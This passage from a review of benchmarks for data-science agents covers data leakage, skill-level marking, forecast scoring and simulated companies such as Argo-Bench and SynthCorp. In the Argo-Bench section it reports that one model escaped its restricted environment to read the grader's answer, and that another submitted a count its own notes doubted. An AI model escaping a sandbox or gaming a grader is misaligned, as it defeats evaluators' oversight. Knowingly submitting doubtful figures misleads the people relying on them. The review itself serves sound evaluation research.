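#### How the headline number hides it

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged patients who die, and recall is the share of deaths that the model flags. When deaths are rare, the same leak can affect the two measures very differently.

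If 20 of 1,000 patients die and a model without data leakage ranks 50 survivors above all 20 of them, its AUROC is 930/980, or 0.95. A doctor working down the list would have to see 70 patients to reach all 20, for a precision of 29%. A model with leakage that ranks those 20 patients first has an AUROC of 1.00 and a precision of 100%. The leakage raises AUROC by only 0.05, which looks like ordinary progress, but more than triples precision.

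LeakBench shows the same pattern with real records. On MIMIC-IV, a research database with 430,731 adult admissions to one hospital centre, leakage raised AUPRC by 0.38 but AUROC by only 0.07. On the invented data, a naive agent's model had an AUPRC of 0.45, which fell to 0.27 when software refitted it without the leaking columns. A model that followed all the rules scored 0.25, so the agent was competent at modeling. But its reported score was far too high, and its original model could not have run on the day of admission.

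A good average can hide other failures too. In records from 12 Chinese hospitals, the AUROC was 0.925 overall but 0.866 at the worst hospital. In a simulated move to a new hospital, a carefully built model's AUROC dropped to 0.53 for patients with unfamiliar diagnosis codes. The same groups had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.96 in the real hospitals, so an unfamiliar code is a reason to check a prediction but doesn't prove it wrong.

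#### Catching a leak by its source

A filter that looks for suspicious column names is easy to defeat. Bao and colleagues renamed the leaking columns, for example by labeling length of stay as a severity index, and a name filter that had caught the leak in all ten runs caught it in none. Their own check looks at where each value came from. It gives a column the value 1 if it is available at the prediction time and 0 if it isn't, and for a feature built from several columns it takes

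*A*<sub>feature</sub> = min(*A*<sub>1</sub>, *A*<sub>2</sub>, …).

Suppose the shop's owner combines the days since a customer's last order before 30 April, which is available, with the number of orders in May, which isn't. The new feature's availability is min(1, 0) = 0, whatever she names it. A feature with no stated source fails automatically. The check caught the leak in all ten runs, and dropping the flagged columns and refitting the model fixed it.

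The check relies on what an agent declares, so it would miss a false statement about a feature's source. LeakBench also needs outside review. Its builders drew the rules from published guidance on clinical prediction, but they set the numerical limits themselves, and independent clinicians haven't yet confirmed the labels for when each column is available.

### Marking individual skills

A single score for a long task doesn't show which step went wrong. AgenticDataBench is meant to locate the failure by breaking each task into skills. Sun and colleagues collected 6,510 data science solutions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. A language model split them into 29,602 steps, and repeated rounds of grouping reduced these to 433 skills, such as "Handling Missing Data". The benchmark's 344 tasks need 23.5 skills each on average. Of the tasks, 102 come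 from the business of the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, and the other 242 use public datasets.

Marking has two stages. A program first compares the agent's output with the answer key, using one of five methods suited to tables, predictive models, structured data files, charts or text. For predictive models, the score is a measure such as mean squared error, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. A language model then compares the agent's solution with the reference solution and marks how well the agent applied each skill listed for the task.

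The best of 12 combinations of model and harness, Kimi K2.5 in Codex, scored 48.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 46.6% in Claude Code but 31.6% in Codex, where it often stopped before producing a solution. The skill marks can help explain such differences. For example, agents in the DA-Agent harness did badly on model training because the harness's limit of one minute per step cut off training on wide tables, so they had to settle for simpler models. With only an overall score, it would have looked as if the agents didn't know how to train better ones.

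Sun and colleagues take the broad agreement between skill marks and task scores as support for the skill marks. This evidence is weak because the language model that gives the marks also receives the task score and is supposed to keep its marks in line with it. A better test would compare its marks with those of data scientists who hadn't seen the scores.

Three of the Ant Group domains cover different parts of predictive work:

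| Domain | Work | Scores across the 12 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Predicting which customers will respond | 18.9% to 47.5% |
| Loan Model | Building credit risk models | 33.6% to 43.9% |
| Loan Risk | Monitoring models already in use | 52.7% to 74.0% |

Agents did much better at monitoring models than at building them, probably because the monitoring tasks rely on calculating measures from existing records. In the shop, a similar task would be to compare May's predictions with May's orders and report how many were right, a descriptive question that one SQL query could answer. An agent responsible for the model would also have to decide how often to check, how large a drop in accuracy should worry the owner, and whether to refit the model or redefine the target.

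## Grading forecasts and decisions by what happens next

Even an accurate model of which customers will stop buying helps the shop's owner only if she acts on it, for example by sending some of them a voucher. A real shop's records can't show how the same customer behaved both with a voucher and without one, but a simulated business can produce both outcomes because its customers follow rules written for the simulation.

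In Argo-Bench, which Tomitsuka and colleagues released in October 2026, agents work for a simulated New York food-delivery company, and the grader compares their actions with the simulator's hidden records.

### A simulated year of deliveries

The company handles 81 million orders in 2024 from 3.4 million active customers. Tomitsuka and colleagues chose food delivery because the city publishes quarterly figures on delivery apps' orders, fees and courier pay. They built the simulation from 34 public datasets and reports. They used some unchanged, such as a list of the city's 45,834 restaurants, and took only a pattern from others, such as how long taxi drivers' shifts last in Chicago. They used the city's published totals as targets, and the simulated figures per delivery came within 5% of them in 13 of 16 quarterly comparisons. In the other three, courier pay was 6 to 9% too high.

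The team also planted fraud, including couriers who steal orders after pickup and customers who open new accounts to collect promotions. The simulator then wrote out the year as the 235-table warehouse that agents query. The warehouse follows the format of Oracle E-Business Suite, software that large companies use for orders, payroll and accounts. It leaves out facts the company would not know, such as which couriers are thieves. In 99 of the 210 tasks, the agent also sees no records after a cutoff month.

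Anyone can download one version of this world, but official scores come from a second version with different customers, couriers and answers, so memorizing the public one doesn't help. In an early round, Gemini 3.8 Flash broke out of its restricted environment in three runs of one task, found the grader and submitted the answer it read there. Tomitsuka and colleagues discarded that round and reran everything in isolated environments with no network access.

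### Filing an action

After querying the warehouse and analysing the results in Python, an agent files its decision by calling a function such as `ban_couriers` or `file_forecasts`. A figure that appears only in its written reply receives no credit. The table lists the main kinds of filing, and some tasks require more than one.

| Filing | Tasks | What earns points |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 72 | A small error and a realistic range |
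| Bans and frozen payouts | 43 | Money saved, after the cost of mistakes |
| Tables for a dashboard | 36 | Every row and value correct |
| Reported figures | 22 | The share of values within a set tolerance |
| Budget plans | 9 | The share of the possible savings achieved |

For bans, every account has a price. Reviewing an account usually costs $2, a fraudster left in place costs the company the money it goes on to lose, and a wrongly banned customer or courier costs the profit the company would have earned from them. The score is

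100 × max(0, 1 − cost / *C*),

where "cost" is the total cost of the agent's list and *C* is the cost of banning nobody or banning everybody, whichever is cheaper.

In one task, 243 couriers split refunds with regular customers who falsely report that their food never arrived. Leaving all of these couriers in place would cost $34,077. An agent that banned exactly these couriers would spend $486 on reviews and score 98.6 on this part of the task. If it also banned 40 honest couriers, each worth the typical $384, its cost would rise to $15,926 and its score would fall to 53, although 86% of its bans would be right. The task is hard because another 729 couriers are honest but have a regular customer whose deliveries really do get stolen. At their best settings, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 99 and GPT-6 Astra scored 49.

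### Scoring a forecast and its range

An agent files each forecast as a single figure, which should be its median estimate, and an 80% interval, a range that should contain the outcome four times out of five. Argo-Bench marks both with the weighted interval score, a measure from research on forecasting epidemics. For a median *m*, an interval from *l* to *u* and an outcome *y*, the score is

WIS = [ ½ |*y* − *m*| + 0.1 × (*u* − *l*) + *d* ] / 1.5,

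where *d* is the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval, or 0 if it falls inside. Lower is better.

Suppose two analysts forecast the shop's paid sales for June. Both give a median of 90, and the shop then sells 100.

| Interval | Half the median's error | Tenth of the width | Distance outside | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 to 95 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 7.33 |
| 75 to 105 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 5.33 |

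The wider interval scores better because it contains the outcome. If the shop had sold 92, the narrow one would have scored better, with 1.33 against 2.67. Before the division by 1.5, raising the top of an interval by one unit always adds 0.1 to the score, and it saves 1 if the outcome is higher still. Raising it is therefore worthwhile as long as the chance of a higher outcome is above 10%. The same applies at the bottom, so a forecaster does best on average by giving an 80% interval that leaves what they believe is a 10% chance on each side.

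Argo-Bench can't average raw scores, because some forecasts are in dollars and others in hours. It first converts every value *v*, including the outcome, to

*g*(*v*) = asinh((*v* − *r*) / *s*),

where *r* is a reference forecast and *s* is its standard deviation. For most forecasts, the reference simply repeats the last month the agent can see. The function asinh is almost a straight line near zero and flattens out further away, which keeps a few enormous misses from dominating the average. The grade is then

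100 × (1 − WIS / 0.623).

The constant 0.623 is the median score of the reference forecasts. A perfect forecast gets 100, one that matches the typical reference gets 0, and the lowest possible grade is −200. Because the conversion keeps scores in the same order, reporting an honest median and interval is still the best choice, except in a few cases near the −200 floor.

#### Forecasting May from April

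One task is based on a real law, which raised New York's minimum pay for delivery couriers to $19.56 per hour online on 1 April 2024. When a courier's weekly pay falls short, the simulated company pays the difference, and in April these payments came to $1.44 million. The agent sees records up to 30 April and the company's plan for 2.31 million courier hours in May, and has to forecast May's payments.

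Under the planned hours, the company will owe couriers about $45 million. The payments are roughly the gap between that sum and what couriers earn from deliveries, so a 1% error in forecasting their earnings changes the answer by about $450,000. The reference solution works out the rule from April's invoices and estimates May's earnings from the normal weeks, excluding one week in April that had unusually few orders. Its interval ran from −$92,494 to $211,349. The true figure was $33,266, and the solution scored 94. Repeating April's figure would have scored −1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 72 at its best setting, GPT-6 Sol scored 5, and the other 12 models scored below zero.

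### Results

Tomitsuka and colleagues tested 14 models that were available in September 2026. The table gives average scores out of 100 for some of them. A task counts as solved if the agent scores at least 95.

| Model | All tasks | Tasks solved | Forecasts | Fraud | Dashboards | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.5 | 34.8% | 35.3 | 66.1 | 84.6 | 90.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 51.8 | 28.6% | 34.6 | 62.5 | 54.1 | 75.6 |
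| GPT-6 Astra | 51.8 | 27.6% | 39.5 | 48.0 | 71.0 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.5 | 24.8% | 38.4 | 47.6 | 63.4 | 87.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 28.4 | 14.3% | 15.8 | 33.6 | 18.8 | 73.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.5 | 1.4% | 0.4 | 9.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 |

Forecasting was the weakest area for 13 of the 14 models, but the columns use different scales. A forecasting score of 35 means that a model did clearly better than the typical reference, not that it got 35% of its forecasts right. The threshold for counting a task as solved is also strict for forecasts. Even the reference solution to the May task, which scored 94, would not have met it.

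The agents' 80% intervals contained the outcome in only 44.8% of 4,553 forecasts. December explains some of the misses, because the warehouse covers a single year and no agent could have learned from it how much orders rise over the holidays. But in the other months, the agents' intervals still contained the outcome only 44.7% of the time, compared with 21 of 32 cases (66%) for a simple reference forecast that repeats the last figure. A manager who used the agents' ranges to decide how much cash to set aside would run short far more often than the ranges implied.

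Tomitsuka and colleagues also checked whether their grade encouraged this overconfidence. For 96.7% of the forecasts, an agent that believed its own interval could not have expected a better grade from a different one. They compared this with a common alternative that scores each forecast by its improvement over the reference, with a minimum of zero. Under that rule, a narrower interval would have raised the expected score in about 72% of cases, because a forecaster who expects to do worse than the reference can take the risk without losing points.

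A grade depends heavily on the reference. When the team regraded the same forecasts of June courier pay against the company's plan, a much more precise reference, the average score fell from 84.7 to 6.0, even though the forecasts' median error was only 1.57%. People who could already see the outcome set seven of the references. Leaving out the six tasks that use them changes no score by more than 3.8 points, and Opus still ranks first.

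### Sound methods with the wrong aim

In one family of tasks, the agent must decide where to cut $9.6 million from the $24 million a year that the company spends on courier bonuses. At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra worked much as a trained economist would. It found places and times where the company had withheld bonuses at random, used them to estimate how many extra courier hours the bonuses produced, and cut those that added the fewest hours.

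But the company pays bonuses mainly to avoid surge pay, the higher rates it has to offer when couriers are scarce, rather than to get more courier hours. Cutting bonuses in the wrong places would raise surge pay by more than the cut saved. Claude Opus 5.5 worked this out from the data and cut the bonuses that prevented the least surge pay per dollar.

| Plan | Net saving | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The same percentage cut everywhere | $402,037 | 0 |
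| GPT-6 Astra | −$86,281 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $3,089,763 | 99 |
| Best possible | about $3,116,000 | 100 |

The score is how much more a plan saves than the uniform cut, as a percentage of the largest possible extra saving. Both agents met the budget, so a grader that checked only the total would have passed both. When the request explained what bonuses were for and mentioned the random trial, Astra's score rose to 74.9, and the average over 47 combinations of model and reasoning effort rose from 18.5 to 61.7. Much of the difficulty was therefore in working out what the company wanted. Agents also fell short at this when Zhang and Coston asked them to build predictive models.

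Past decisions misled an agent in another task, which asks it to review 308 couriers whom the company's fraud software had warned but not removed. The request suggested using earlier cases to learn what a thief looks like. GPT-6 Astra treated the couriers whom the company had removed as thieves and most of the others as honest, and trained several models on these labels. It reached a high AUROC of 0.932 on later cases, but 254 of the 456 earlier couriers whom the company had never removed were thieves too. Astra banned one courier and caught none of the 78 thieves it was meant to find.

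When a shorter version of the request left out the suggestion, Astra compared delivery locations with customers' buildings, caught 40 of the 78 and banned no honest courier. The two versions also differed in other ways, so the suggestion may not explain the whole difference. The first model would have scored well on the company's own labels, and its flaws showed up only in the simulator's hidden records.

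Some agents noticed a problem but continued anyway. In a task about how often the courier app reports its location, the data warehouse keeps only some of the reports, and 46 of 47 runs got every monthly count wrong. GPT-6 Astra wrote in its notes that its count didn't establish how many reports the app had sent, but it still submitted the count.

### How far to trust a simulated company

Each model attempted each task only once at each level of reasoning effort. The 95% confidence interval for Opus's average, 52.0 to 67.1, accounts for the choice of tasks but not for variation between runs, which can matter. On one search for restaurants involved in refund fraud, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at two levels of effort, identifying the ten guilty groups without freezing an innocent restaurant's payouts, and failed at the other two. Tomitsuka and colleagues acknowledge the limitation of single attempts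 and don't rank Astra, Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol against each other. Opus's lead of 7.7 to 10 points over these three is better supported.

All the tasks also share one simulated city and one year. The second version of the world isn't an independent check because it comes from the same simulator. Tomitsuka and colleagues would like to simulate several years so that agents could learn from earlier holidays and market shocks.

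The warehouse is unrealistically clean, with no abandoned tables or conflicting figures. Three consultants with 14 to 31 years of experience in such systems called this the biggest difference from their customers' data. Tomitsuka and colleagues reply that if an old table disagreed with a current one, the right answer would depend on an unwritten convention. They could have supplied documentation to settle such cases, but the benchmark would then test how well agents use documentation. This is a reasonable choice, but it leaves out the problem of the shop's `orders_backup` table, so the scores probably overstate the agents' ability in this respect.

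The budget tasks depend most on the authors' assumptions. When an agent cuts bonuses, a formula written by Tomitsuka and colleagues determines how much surge pay rises, and no real company has tested the plans. They reply that they left out of the tasks any behaviour that public figures can't confirm, and that Argo-Bench compares agents without estimating how they would perform at a real company. Only nine tasks involve such plans, so a mistaken formula would have little effect on the overall ranking.

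A simulator can also leave traces that make fraud easier to find. Ordinary refunds for missing items charge the restaurant 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the price. The planted refunds charge other percentages, and all 664 of them occur at the 98 restaurants set up as fraudulent or as innocent lookalikes. An agent can find every suspect in one pass, although it still has to work out which ones are fraudulent. Tomitsuka and colleagues kept the tasks because fixing the refunds would have changed the whole simulated world, and they don't claim that a successful method would work on real fraud.

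Their employer, TextQL, also has an interest in the results. It sells a data agent called Ana to companies that keep their records in systems such as Oracle and SAP, and general models struggle with this kind of data on Argo-Bench. Garfinkle (2026) reported in *The startup Blackstone just backed to turn any exec's data question into* that the company raised $17 million in April in a round led by Blackstone's early-stage investment arm. The 14 systems tested don't include Ana, so the benchmark doesn't directly promote it. The team published the tasks, one warehouse and the agents' transcripts, so outsiders can check much of the work. They can't check the simulator and graders, which the team kept private so that models can't learn the answers.

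### SynthCorp: a messier company with easier questions

Google's *SynthCorp* also uses a simulated company's hidden history as an answer key, but it includes complications that Argo-Bench leaves out. A developer describes a business and the complications to include. Language models propose events, a person approves them, and software runs them in order on a virtual calendar. Routine events, such as a day's coffee sales, add rows. Disruptive events change how the company keeps its records.

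In one example, a coffee shop starts recording customers' milk choices on the third day. That change adds a column that is empty for earlier sales, leaves behind an old copy of the table and produces a memo announcing it. The tables and documents therefore agree about what happened, and a hidden log records why. The first version has seven simulated companies and 256 tasks. The largest company, a coffee chain, has about 1,400 tables, and in 68% of its tasks the right table has redundant copies.

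The log can reveal mistakes in the answer key that a person looking only at the final database would probably miss. One question asks how many customers held the Bronze level of a loyalty scheme on 21 August. Five days later, the company reassigned customers' levels and overwrote the old ones. The first draft of the answer key counted the current levels and got 880, but a history table gives the right figure, 826. Language models found the error by checking the key against the log. Opus 5.5 answered 880 in all 12 of its runs, which would have counted as correct under the uncorrected key.

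On *SynthCorp*, Opus scored 88.8% overall when it could search the company's files, compared with 54.6% when it saw only the schema. In more than half of its remaining failures with file access, it computed the right numbers but presented them in a different format. The same model solved 34.8% of the tasks in Argo-Bench. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their marking rules. A query can compute the answers to *SynthCorp*'s questions from existing records. On Argo-Bench's finance tasks, which exclude forecasts, Opus averaged 90.0, much closer to its *SynthCorp* score.

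*SynthCorp* can't yet grade decisions as Argo-Bench does, because its simulated customers don't behave realistically enough. From the eighth day on, at least 82% of the coffee chain's receipts each day are timestamped 6 a.m. The simulated insurance company receives 1.24 claims per policy per year, more than a typical insurer does. These flaws matter little for testing whether a system can find the right table, but a forecast of the chain's busiest hours would only reflect a flaw in the simulation. The developers leave business decisions, such as planning a marketing campaign, to future work.
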